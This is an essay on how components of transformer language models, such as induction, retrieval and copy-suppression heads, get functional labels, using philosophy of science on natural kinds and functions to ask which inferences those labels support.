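# When a functional label for a neural network component names a real kind

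## How components of a language model get their names

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every candidate for what comes next. Nobody programs its inner workings. Training adjusts its weights, often billions of them, until the predictions are good. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability then try to find out what each part has come to do. They have given many parts functional labels, such as "induction head", "retrieval head" and "copy-suppression head", that describe what the part seems to do. Such a label may name a real kind, meaning a class of components similar enough, for a common reason, that what researchers learn from some of them holds for the others. Or it may record only what one team saw in one experiment.

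### Where a head reads and what it writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream for each token position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities for the next token.

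Each layer has two blocks. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block consists of simple units called neurons, which process each position separately. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The attention block consists of attention heads, which are the only components that move information from one position to another. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has twelve layers with twelve heads each. Researchers refer to a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so "10.7" means head 7 in layer 10.

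At a given position $i$, a head computes an attention weight $A_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$ itself. The weights are positive and add up to one. The head also multiplies the stream at position $j$, written $x_j$, by a matrix $W_V$, which gives a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$. What the head adds to the stream at $i$ on account of source position $j$ is then

$$A_{ij}\, W_O\, v_j$$

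where $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. The sum over all $j$ is the head's whole output. The product $W_O W_V$ is the heart of the OV circuit, which settles what the head writes. The attention weights come from two other matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Together they give each pair of positions a score, $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$, and a standard function called the softmax turns the scores into weights. This is the QK circuit, and it settles where the head reads. A head "attends to" a token when the weight on it is large.

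In the expression above, the attention weight is a number that scales the vector beside it. With a different $W_O$, the head would attend to the same tokens but write something else. Elhage and colleagues point out that this separation can cause errors. For example, if one head helps to complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", it attends from "in" and from "at" back to "keep", and what it writes because of "keep" makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely. The same head must therefore also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. They often saw such errors in small models.

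The split matters for naming because two heads can share an attention pattern and have opposite effects. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found an example in GPT-2 Small. Some heads attend to a person's name and raise the probability that the name comes next. Two others attend to names in much the same way but lower that probability, so attention patterns alone would not distinguish the two groups.

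### The tools and their vocabulary

Early work on transformers relied on attention patterns, since they are easy to plot and often look sensible. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the experiments that undermined this approach in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Very different attention patterns could yield the same prediction. Deleting the tokens with the most attention often changed little, while deleting low-attention tokens sometimes ruined the output. Researchers turned instead to interventions, in which they change something inside the network and observe the result.

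Ablation, the crudest intervention, removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the component's average output. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the reference set, such as which name a head is passing on, but keeps information that is constant, such as the fact that the head is passing on a name. The choice of reference set therefore determines what the experiment removes.

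Activation patching is a more targeted method, in which the experimenter runs the model on one input, saves a component's activation, and inserts it into a run on a different input. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, for example, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) save the internal state of a word like "he" when it follows a name like "Newton", substitute it for the ordinary state of "he" in a set of questions about the word, and measure how far the answers shift. The shift shows how much information "Newton" had passed to "he". A variant called path patching makes the swap only along chosen routes, so the experimenter can separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads.

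Researchers use these tools to look for circuits, which are subsets of the network's components and connections that carry out a given behaviour. (The word has a narrower sense in "QK circuit" and "OV circuit", where it means a pathway through one head.) *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes the usual test, that the subset should closely reproduce the full model's performance on the task.

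Polysemanticity and superposition make it hard to list a model's components by function. A component is polysemantic when it plays several unrelated roles, as when one neuron responds to several unlike concepts. Superposition is the packing of more features into a space than it has dimensions, which forces the features to overlap. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and that by the middle of a fifty-layer model the stream carries the output of about a hundred times as many neurons as it has dimensions. A component therefore need not have only one job. For this reason, some researchers have stopped using heads and neurons as units and instead train sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-describe a model's activations as sums of a few directions.

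### Three heads, and the road to a name

Three labels will serve as running examples. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If B followed A earlier, the model predicts B after the next A. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a text that begins "The cat sat on the mat" and later repeats "The cat", where induction heads favour "sat on the mat". A retrieval head copies an answer out of a long document. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park inside thousands of words of unrelated text and asked the model what to do in San Francisco. They then looked for heads that attended to each word of the hidden sentence as the model produced it. A copy-suppression head lowers the probability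 of a word that would merely be repeated. After "All's fair in love and", the early layers of GPT-2 Small favour "love" because the word has just appeared. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that head 10.7 lowers the probability of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

Cho and colleagues describe how heads usually get their names. Researchers choose a set of tasks or inputs, find the heads that matter for them by ablation or circuit search, and name those heads after the task or the behaviour they display. The work of Wang and colleagues is the textbook example. Each sentence in their task introduces two people, names one of them again as the giver of an object, and stops just before naming the recipient. If Mary and John are shopping and John hands over a drink, the right next word is "Mary". The team used path patching to find which heads directly affected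 the difference between the two names' logits. Three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) increased the difference in favour of the right name. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on that name. The team guessed that the heads copy whatever they attend to, called them Name Mover Heads, and tested the guess by passing names through each head's OV circuit. The name that went in was among the five tokens the head promoted most in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

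That is good evidence of copying. But the team passed only names through the heads, because the task was about names, so the check cannot distinguish a head that copies only names from one that copies words of any sort. The label's reference to names therefore comes from the choice of task.

Two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, pushed the other way. Wang and colleagues called them Negative Name Mover Heads and speculated that they help the model to hedge. A year later McDougall and colleagues studied 10.7 on ordinary web text and concluded that it suppresses copying in general, including the copying of names. They also found that it ranked highest of all the heads in GPT-2 Small on a measure of "anti-induction", which means making the continuation suggested by a repeated pattern less likely. Olsson's team had already reported anti-induction heads in other models. McDougall and colleagues also discussed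 the label "calibration head", because 10.7 makes the model less overconfident, but they allowed that this effect might be incidental to the reason such heads form. By then 10.7 had three descriptions and a tentative fourth. These are compatible as accounts of what the head does on particular inputs, but they lead to quite different predictions about new inputs. The oldest description was still in use in 2026, when *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* listed 10.7 as a negative name mover in its table of the roles from the original study.

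Cho and colleagues argue that naming heads by function produces an ever-growing dictionary of separate names, hides how heads relate to one another, and copes badly with heads that do several things. By contrast, *HydraHead* (2026), which uses head-level analysis to design a new attention architecture, calls attention heads "meaningful and well-studied functional units". It cites earlier findings that a small fraction of heads accounts for most of a model's capability on many tasks, and that individual heads track particular grammatical relations. Those findings show that heads are unequal and that some specialise, but not that the existing names describe the specialities correctly. The history of head 10.7 suggests checking each head's name separately.

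### Wishful mnemonics

The worry predates neural language models. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", which criticized, among other things, the habit of naming pieces of a program after grand mental abilities. He called such names wishful mnemonics. Paine (2009), in a blog post with the same title, explains that they describe what the programmer would like the code to do rather than what it does. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's argument that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and is the person most likely to be misled. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could still persuade anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

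Mitchell makes the same complaint about benchmarks. Researchers named tests after the skills they hoped to measure, such as reading comprehension, and journalists then announced in headlines that computers had become better readers than people.

The parallel with attention heads is imperfect. McDermott's programmer named a piece of code in the hope that it would work, whereas Wang's team named heads after measuring them. Heads also already have neutral names, such as "10.7", that serve the same purpose as McDermott's G0034, so one can always ask what a functional label adds. For induction heads, it adds a fair amount. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) attributes part of their success to the fact that their function concerns sequences of tokens, the units the model works on, and that nobody defined it in advance from abstract human concepts.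 But Olsson's team took the name from an analogy with inductive reasoning, and a reader who relies on the analogy will expect the heads to do more than continue repeated strings.

In everyday use, "retrieval" includes finding a relevant fact and putting it in one's own words. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) objects that the original test for retrieval heads picks out only those that copy text word for word, and may miss heads that find relevant material by its meaning. It proposes a different criterion and calls the heads that meet it "query-focused retrieval heads". *DySCO* (2026), which builds on that criterion, cites several ways of identifying retrieval heads. Two teams reporting on "retrieval heads" may therefore be studying different sets of heads.

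### What "this is an induction head" can mean

Much of the confusion arises because people use one sentence to make three different claims. An example is "Head 5.5 of GPT-2 Small is an induction head", a classification made by Wang's team.

A head may be called an induction head for its attention pattern alone, if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one when text repeats. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) deliberately identifies its heads this way. So does *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), on the ground that the ability to copy is spread over nearly all heads and so does little to distinguish them. The attention pattern is a sensible way to shortlist heads, but it has a problem as a definition because what a head attends to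 doesn't determine how it changes the prediction. An anti-induction head has the same attention pattern but makes the attended token less likely to be predicted, so a test of attention alone would label it an induction head.

The statement may also cover the head's effect on the output, meaning that the head attends to that token and raises its logit. Olsson and colleagues require both. They concede that their group's earlier work used the name vaguely, for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and they now define it by behaviour on repeated strings of random tokens. Random tokens are a demanding test because the head gets no help from ordinary word statistics, but they are also unlike the model's usual input.

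In the most ambitious version of the claim, an induction head serves a function for the model on real text, and this is the reason to care about it. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might be the main mechanism of in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They kept this hypothesis separate from the definition so that they could test it. This was prudent, because two results bear on the heads' function without affecting the claims about their attention and output. Wang's team found that head 5.5 and three other induction heads contribute to the "Mary and John" task, but not by continuing a repeated string. Other heads use their output as a sign that one name has occurred twice and as a pointer to where it first appeared. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that, as models grow, removing induction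 heads hurts learning from a handful of examples little more than removing heads at random. There is also some doubt about whether the function belongs to the induction head alone, since it depends on a head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the token before it, and Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the induction head is only one component in the path from input to prediction.

The three claims take very different amounts of work to establish. Someone with a new model can check the attention pattern of every head in an afternoon. Establishing a head's effect on the output takes longer, and establishing its job may take a research project of its own. Labels are appealing because they could save this work. A researcher could find the attention pattern, apply the name, and infer the rest from what others have found in other heads. What would heads with the same name need to share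 for that inference to be sound?

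## What would make a class of components a real kind

Philosophers have asked the same question about gold, tigers and diseases. They call classes that support such inferences natural kinds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes natural kinds as the real groupings in the world, which people discover through inquiry, and notes that the term is an honorific that separates these groupings from arbitrary ones.

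Chemical kinds are at one extreme. Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, points out that a chemist who has measured the boiling point of one pure sample of diethyl ether has measured it for diethyl ether in general, and that a colleague would repeat the experiment only to check for mistakes. At the other extreme, Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, considers the class of events in which something travels to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower. This class is precisely defined and has many members, but no science has a law about it, and you can infer almost nothing else about an event from its membership. A precise definition is therefore not enough to make a class a real kind. Olsson's team defined "induction head" precisely, but the definition leaves open whether the class is more like diethyl ether or more like Fodor's class of events.

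### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the problem its standard form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a predicate, "grue", that applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same observations thus seem to support both the prediction that emeralds first examined after that date will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. The two inferences have the same logical form, but nobody would predict blue. Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible and predicates like "grue" unprojectible. He attributed the difference to entrenchment, meaning that people have long made predictions with "green" but not with "grue".

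Suppose a team tests an attention head on a thousand strings of repeated random tokens, and the head continues every one. The results fit both "continues repeated strings" and "continues repeated strings of random tokens, and tracks punctuation in all other text". Testing another thousand such strings would not show which description is correct. Some heads do have several unrelated functions, so the team needs a better reason to reject the second description than that it sounds contrived.

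Entrenchment would be a poor reason here. The usual objection to Goodman is that a record of past use shows which words people have relied on but doesn't explain why those words worked. This objection is stronger in a field whose labels are only a few years old. Head 10.7 is still called a "negative name mover", which is entrenchment of a sort, but this is no evidence that the narrower name projects better.

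Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, holds that to judge a hypothesis projectible is to judge it plausible in light of the best-supported theories available, and that new evidence can overturn the judgement. Boyd finds the underlying point in John Locke. If every observed sample of a substance has some power because of its microscopic structure, we may expect the same power in other samples only if we have reason to think they share that structure. A name based on surface marks alone gives no such reason. An attention pattern is a surface mark in this sense, since very different weights can produce it.

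### Clusters with a common cause

Boyd's own account is the one that philosophers of biology and psychology discuss most. It starts from the fact that some of the best examples of natural kinds have no strict definition. Nearly all cats have tails, but Manx cats don't, and they are still cats. Boyd proposes that many kinds are homeostatic property clusters, whose members tend to share a set of properties because some mechanism makes those properties occur together. In a sexually reproducing species, interbreeding is part of the mechanism. A member may lack a few of the properties, and some cases will be impossible to classify. Boyd regards this vagueness as correct because new species arise from old ones through intermediate populations, so a definition that forced every animal into one species or another would misdescribe how evolution works.

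The philosopher Ian Hacking objected that people, rather than nature, group things by family resemblance. Boyd answers that this depends on whether a cause or a convention holds the cluster together. The definition of "fish fork" is largely a matter of convention, because nobody needs the category for scientific explanation, while the definition of "gene" has to follow what biologists find out.

For "induction head" to be a kind in Boyd's sense, several properties would have to occur together more often than chance would allow, and something would have to cause them to do so. These properties might include attending to the token after an earlier occurrence, raising that token's logit, depending on an earlier head that marks each position with its predecessor, and helping the model to learn from context. Training is the obvious candidate for the cause, because ordinary text is full of repeated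 names and phrases, and a model that uses the repetition predicts better. Boyd would have less trouble than Olsson's team had with the group's earlier, looser use of the name, since a loose cluster can be a real kind if someone can explain what produces it.

Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, objects that something can be a natural kind without being a homeostatic property cluster, and vice versa. Electrons, for example, are plausibly a kind that needs no mechanism to keep its members alike. Magnus concludes that Boyd has described what underlies some natural kinds but has not defined what a natural kind is. This is a fair criticism of the account as a definition, but it is less of a problem for using the account here, because the regularities in a trained network need a cause.

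### How much the classifier contributes

Boyd relies on mechanisms to make kinds objective. But Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that human interests influence which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms count as the same type, and where one mechanism stops and the next begins. The consequence, quoted in the blog post *In Response to Craver* (2016), is that scientists can lump or split the same supposed kind differently depending on which mechanism they consult.

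All three choices arise for induction heads. The mechanism that defines the class could be the training process that produces the heads or the wiring by which they work. Two heads whose wiring differs in detail could count as the same type or as different types. The boundary of the mechanism is also uncertain, because an induction head cannot work without the earlier head that supplies its information. Someone who wants to edit a single head will draw the boundary around that head, while someone explaining how the model continues a repeated phrase will include the earlier head and perhaps some later components that use the result.

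Defenders of Boyd reply that the account doesn't limit a kind to a single mechanism, so one can cite every mechanism that sustains the cluster. This answers part of Craver's first point but not the others, since one still has to decide what counts as one mechanism. Craver concludes only that convention plays a partial role in these decisions. The properties still have to occur together before anyone can argue about why they do.

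The British philosopher John Dupré accepts classifications that depend on people's interests. *The Disorder of Things* (1993) sets out his position, called promiscuous realism. The world contains many real similarities and differences, and people with different purposes pick out different ones, so the same objects can belong to several equally legitimate classifications. Botanists have traditionally put onions and garlic in the lily family, cooks have good reason to keep them apart from lilies, and neither group is mistaken. On this view, a researcher who studies repetition may group attention heads by their effect on repeated text, while an engineer who wants to save memory may group the same heads by how far back they read.

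One worry about promiscuous realism is that it counts too many classes as kinds. Magnus discusses the view in a chapter of *Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds* called "The menace of triviality". If any purpose can justify a classification, then "heads that matter on my benchmark" is a kind for anyone who cares about the benchmark. Dupré does require real similarities, so a label must still support inferences that are useful for its purpose. But a reader who finds the label elsewhere needs to know what that purpose was. For example, "Name Mover Head" was a reasonable label in a study of names, but it misleads someone who wants to know what the head does with verbs.

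### Two lighter requirements

In *Natural Kinds as Nodes in Causal Networks* (2018), Muhammad Ali Khalidi proposes that a kind corresponds to one or a few properties whose presence causes many others. He drops the requirement that a mechanism keep the cluster together. Camillo adopts this account in *Interpreting Continuism as a Mechanistic Thesis* and describes it as less demanding than Boyd's. Camillo argues that it keeps the advantages of the stronger theories, including accurate prediction, new inferences and the ability to manipulate things.

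Applied to attention heads, Khalidi's account looks at what the heads cause rather than what produces them. For heads that match the current token to an earlier one and copy the token that followed it to count as a kind, this matching and copying would have to cause further effects. For example, such heads might improve the model's predictions late in a text, supply information to particular later heads, and fail in predictable ways when the experimenter removes an earlier head. But almost every property has some effects, and removing almost any head changes some output a little. The account therefore needs a standard for how many effects are enough, which causal structure alone does not supply.

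Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) holds that a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. The description may contain errors. One observer might prefer a very short description that is wrong a tenth of the time, and another a longer one that is nearly always right, and Dennett thinks both may have found real patterns. "Induction head" passes this test if the label and a short list of exceptions let us predict a head's behaviour nearly as well as a full record of its attention and output on every text would. This is the easiest of the tests to run, since anyone can write down predictions and count the errors.

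Dennett's test may also be too easy to pass. Goedecke's *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind* connects Dennett's paper with probes, small classifiers that researchers train to find a concept in a model's activations. A powerful enough probe can find a concept that the model doesn't use. Goedecke compares this to finding all the prime numbers in an endless row of zeros by counting to the third, fifth, seventh and so on. The primes come from the rule for reading the row. A label with enough exceptions and special cases has the same weakness, because the predictions come from the person applying it. Goedecke proposes distrusting any pattern unless researchers can visibly change the model's behaviour by turning the pattern up or down. This adds a causal requirement to Dennett's predictive one and brings the test closer to Khalidi's.

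### One behaviour, two mechanisms

None of this settles how to classify things that behave alike but work differently inside. Philosophers call such cases multiple realisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might be a brain state in a mammal, an electronic state in a computer and a state of green slime in an extraterrestrial.

Fodor argues that the sciences above physics are full of kinds whose members have little in common physically, and that this is not a defect. His example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. If the law is true, it applies to monetary exchanges, which people make with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing cheques. A physical description that covered every case would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of alternatives joined by "or". Physicists have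 no use for such a list, and economists don't need it because what the exchanges have in common is economic. The truth of the law does not depend on any physical resemblance between them. Fodor takes a kind to be whatever figures in the laws of a science. He admits that this is circular, because people who disagree about what is a kind will probably disagree about what is a law.

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepts the facts but draws the opposite conclusion. Jade, once thought to be a single mineral, is two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. If millions of green samples appeared to confirm that jade is green, but all of them turned out to be jadeite, they would strongly support the claim that jadeite is green and give no support to the claim that nephrite is. "Jade is green" is therefore two claims joined together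 rather than one well-supported law, and the evidence bears on only one of them.

Kim supports this with a general argument, which Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, retells with a medical example. Suppose 50,000 patients with arthritis have improved on ibuprofen. Each of them is also a patient with "arthritis or lupus". If that category were projectible, the same records would support the claim that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus, and therefore that it helps people with lupus. But the records include no lupus patients, so the category must be unprojectible. Kim thinks multiply realised categories such as pain are in the same position. If Martians have a different physical basis for pain, we can't infer anything about their pain from findings about human pain. In Kim's view, there can be separate theories of human and Martian pain, but no single theory of pain.

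Two hypothetical attention heads, a matching head and a pointer head, raise the same issue. Both continue repeated strings. The matching head relies on an earlier head that marks every position with the token before it. When the current token is A, the matching head attends to a position marked "preceded by A" and copies the token there. The pointer head relies on an earlier head that finds where A occurred before and passes along that position, say position 40. The pointer head then attends to position 41 and copies the token there. On repeated random tokens, the two heads would have the same attention pattern and raise the same logits.

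An intervention could distinguish the matching head from the pointer head. Suppose an experimenter copies the signal each head searches with into a second text, where A occurs at position 90 instead of 40. The matching head should still find the right place, because its signal encodes the token's identity. The pointer head should go to position 41, which is irrelevant in the second text. Removing the head that marks each position with the preceding token would also distinguish them, because it would disable the matching head but not the pointer head.

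Kim's thought experiment applies here almost unchanged. Suppose a team studies fifty induction heads, finds that all of them depend on such a marking head, and later discovers that all fifty were matching heads. The team would have good evidence for its finding about matching heads but no evidence about pointer heads. If a researcher read only that "induction heads depend on a marking head" and removed the marking head from a model with pointer heads to stop it from repeating text, the model would repeat text as before.

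Fodor could reply that much of what researchers want to know is about the copying, however it comes about. Block compares a computer error caused by a bug in a program, which has the same explanation on every machine that runs the program, with one caused by vibration, which can't be explained without looking at the hardware. Both levels have their own generalisations, and neither replaces the other. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, likewise denies that multiple realisation disqualifies higher-level kinds from science.

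Millikan adds a condition that makes Fodor's reply harder to use. A general truth that follows from the definition of a functional term does not count as a law about its instances. If researchers define induction heads as heads that continue repeated strings, then "induction heads continue repeated strings" is true of matching heads and pointer heads alike, but only by definition. Fodor needs generalisations that go beyond the definition and still hold for both. One candidate is that both sorts of head help a model learn a new task from a few examples in its input. This might be true, since the benefit could come from the copying itself, but it is equally possible that only one mechanism is flexible enough. Millikan is generally sceptical of such generalisations. When two things share a property for separate reasons, as the two jade minerals do, an inference from one to the other may have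 a true conclusion, but they have no common nature that makes it true.

Kim's argument can't apply to every division of a class, since any class can be divided in two. Emeralds are either African or non-African, but this doesn't weaken the claim that emeralds are green, because the division makes no difference to their colour. Similarly, finding that some induction heads are in layer 5 and others in layer 6 is no reason to split the class. If every difference counted, no two heads would belong together, since no two have identical weights. Kim considers a similar objection, that brains differ from person to person, and answers that neuroscience is possible only because members of a species are similar enough in the respects that matter. Whether heads are similar enough in the relevant respects is an empirical question.

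Craver's *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (2004) discusses H. M., a patient who lost the ability to form new memories of facts and events after surgeons removed his hippocampus on both sides of the brain to relieve severe epilepsy. He could still learn new skills. Cases like this led neuroscientists to split memory into separate kinds. Craver argues that a difference in underlying machinery only sometimes justifies such a split. For heads, the analogous evidence would be an intervention that disables one group and spares another. The matching head and the pointer head pass that test. Two matching heads that differ only in their exact weights probably would not.

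### Where the verdicts differ

Philosophers would disagree about whether matching heads and pointer heads form a single kind. Kim would recognise each as a kind and drop "induction head" as a scientific category, though the term could remain in everyday use, as "jade" has. Fodor would keep the broader class if researchers found generalisations about it that, like those in economics, hold whatever the underlying mechanism. Boyd's account allows either answer. If the same pressure in training produces both sorts of head and gives them the same further properties, they may belong to one cluster, and some philosophers insist that Boyd never required the mechanism to be uniform across a kind. If each sort has its own typical properties, there are two clusters. Craver would point out that "the same pressure in training" and "different wiring" are both true descriptions, and that the choice between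 them depends partly on the researcher's aims.

Dupré would accept both classifications without asking which one is correct. Khalidi would look at how later heads use the output of matching heads and pointer heads. If they use both outputs in the same way, the broad class is a single node in the causal network; otherwise there are two nodes. Dennett would compare how long and how accurate the descriptions are. The broad label gives a shorter description than the narrow ones but with more errors, and a researcher may reasonably want both descriptions.

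Someone who only needs to predict the output on repeated text can follow Fodor or Dennett and use the broad label, but someone who plans to disable the behaviour by removing a component should follow Kim, since the right component depends on the mechanism. These philosophers disagree less about a class whose members share nothing except passing the test that picked them out. Boyd would find no cause holding the class together, Khalidi would find no further effects, and Kim would find no shared causal powers. Dupré would ask what real similarity the class tracks. All of them want a label to support conclusions that the person who assigned it did not build in.

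### Five inferences a label should support

Researchers regularly draw five conclusions from an attention head's functional label, and a label can support some of them without supporting the rest.

One way to infer that a head does the job in its label is to compute a score from its attention or output. This saves a lot of work when it succeeds, but anti-induction heads show that it can fail.

The effect of an intervention on a component does not establish the component's role. Removing a head may make a model worse at continuing repeated text even if that is not the head's job, just as pulling a fuse silences a car radio although the fuse does not play music. Removing a head may also change nothing because other heads compensate, so the lack of an effect does not show that the head has no role.

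Goodman's puzzle concerns the inference from tested inputs to other inputs. Every experiment uses some sample of text, but the label isn't restricted to that sample. For example, Wang's team tested the Name Mover Heads only on names.

People may also use a label to infer from one model to another. Millikan's distinction between eternal and historical kinds helps explain when this is reasonable. Members of an eternal kind, such as samples of ether, resemble one another because of their intrinsic nature. Members of a historical kind resemble one another because of a shared history, often because they are copies. When a company adapts an existing model for a new purpose, the new version's heads start as copies of the old ones, which is a reason to expect them to be alike. Two models that start from different random weights have no such connection. If their heads are alike, the reason must be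 something like similar training text and a similar architecture, and how confidently we can expect the likeness depends on how strong that reason is.

Finally, people infer from the existence of a behaviour that a particular unit carries it out. Continuing repeated strings is a behaviour of the whole model, which anyone can confirm from its outputs. The claim that one head is responsible goes further, since the behaviour might come from a pair of heads in different layers, many heads that each contribute a little, or a direction in the residual stream that several heads write to. This inference is the easiest to overlook because a name like "induction head" already includes the unit.

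The table below gives an invented example. All four heads are labeled "induction heads" because they have the right attention pattern on repeated random tokens. Each entry shows whether a particular inference from the label would be correct for that head.

| Head | What it really does | Score to role | Effect to role | Tested inputs to others | Model to model | Behaviour to unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
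| A | Continues repeats in every kind of text, and a second model has a head just like it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Continues repeats of random tokens but tracks punctuation in prose; no similar head in the second model | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| C | Continues repeats everywhere, but two other heads do the same and take over if C is missing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | Attends to the right token everywhere but lowers its probability, as does a similar head in the second model | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

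Head B's label would be harmless in a study of random tokens but misleading in a study of prose. Head C's label correctly describes what the head does, but removing the head would not stop the model from repeating itself. Head D is not an induction head by the definition that Olsson's team uses, yet it behaves consistently across texts and models. It may well belong to a real kind, but it has the name of a different one.

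Given a list like this, whether a label names a real kind seems to be a matter of degree. A label may support three of the five inferences, and each of those may hold over a wide or a narrow range, for instance in English prose but not in code, or in small models but not in large ones. Membership in the class is also a matter of degree, since a particular head may have most of the properties in a cluster and lack the rest, as a Manx cat is a cat without a tail. Boyd's warning about species applies here too. If heads form a continuum, calling every head above a certain score an induction head, and no head below it, hides that fact.

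Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also draws on Boyd to argue that, when evaluating whole AI systems, a cluster counts for more if it survives disturbance. Reynolds imagines a system that scores 70% on a reasoning test and 30% on similar problems a day later, and argues that the first score measured something temporary. Reynolds proposes repeating the tests under changed conditions and measuring how well the system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses holds up. One could test an attention head the same way. If its attention, its effect on the output and its dependence on earlier heads stay together when the text and the context change, we have more reason to trust the label than a single high score could provide.

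Whether a label names a real kind still matters when the answer is a matter of degree. Ether is a better kind than "things near the Eiffel Tower", and a label that supports four inferences is more useful than one that supports a single inference. But each inference needs its own evidence. The first two inferences also have a gap, because both end in a claim about a head's role, and "role" can be understood in more than one way. Head C contributes to the model's repetition every time it runs, yet removing it makes no difference, so whether continuing repeats is its function depends on how one defines a function.

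## What it means to say that a component has a function

Most people have two kidneys and could live with one, yet everyone thinks a healthy person's left kidney has a function. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, used this example against philosophers who had defined an organ's function as something the body could not normally do without it. By that standard, scientists who had discovered only the left kidney would have been wrong whatever function they gave it. Similarly, the model doesn't need Head C, the invented head with two backups, but continuing repeats could still be its function.

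Philosophers who reject the necessity test mostly take one of two approaches. Cummins identifies a part's function by what the part contributes to the system that contains it. Larry Wright, in a 1973 article, and Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, identify it by how the part came to be there. Both approaches give the same answer for hearts, so people in biology can often use the word "function" without saying which they mean, but the answers may differ for attention heads.

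### Pumping and thumping

The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function and the noise is a side effect, so a theory of functions has to explain the difference. Cummins starts from how scientists use functions, which is to explain how a complicated system does something by breaking its capacity down into simpler capacities of its parts. An assembly line can make a product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks happen in the right order. A worker can do many other things, but their function on the line is whatever we cite to explain the line's output.

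On this view, a part $x$ of a system $s$ has the function of doing $F$, relative to an analysis of how $s$ does $G$, if $x$ can do $F$ in $s$ and the analysis adequately explains the system's ability to do $G$ partly by citing $x$'s ability to do $F$. Physiologists cite the heart's pumping, but not its noise, when they explain how the circulatory system carries oxygen, food and waste. But if a psychologist used the heart's regular thump to explain some state of mind, making noise would be one of the heart's functions relative to that explanation.

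A part therefore has a causal-role function only relative to some capacity, so the phrase "the function of head 5.5" is incomplete. The head's function may be to find a token and copy it, relative to GPT-2 Small's ability to continue a repeated string. If the capacity is instead the model's ability to choose the right name in the "Mary and John" task, the head's function is to signal that a name has occurred twice. The several descriptions of head 10.7 are also acceptable, as long as each is paired with the capacity it helps to explain.

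### Whether causal roles are too cheap

The usual objection to causal-role functions is that parts acquire them too easily. Cummins considers an example in which every part of the circulatory system makes some sound, the sounds combine into a "circulatory noise", and changes in the heart's rate explain changes in the noise's tempo. This explanation is true and has the form of an analysis, so it seems to give the heart the function of throbbing. Cummins replies that an analysis is interesting to the extent that the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's and different in type, and the organisation connecting the parts is complex. Explaining a noise by smaller noises does badly on all three criteria.

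This reply gives a way to rank analyses but doesn't separate functions from side effects. Critics also point to systems whose parts don't seem to have functions. In a fairly complex analysis of the water cycle, clouds contribute rain, yet it sounds odd to say that making rain is their function. A defender of causal roles can accept the oddity, since a claim about a causal role doesn't suggest a purpose.

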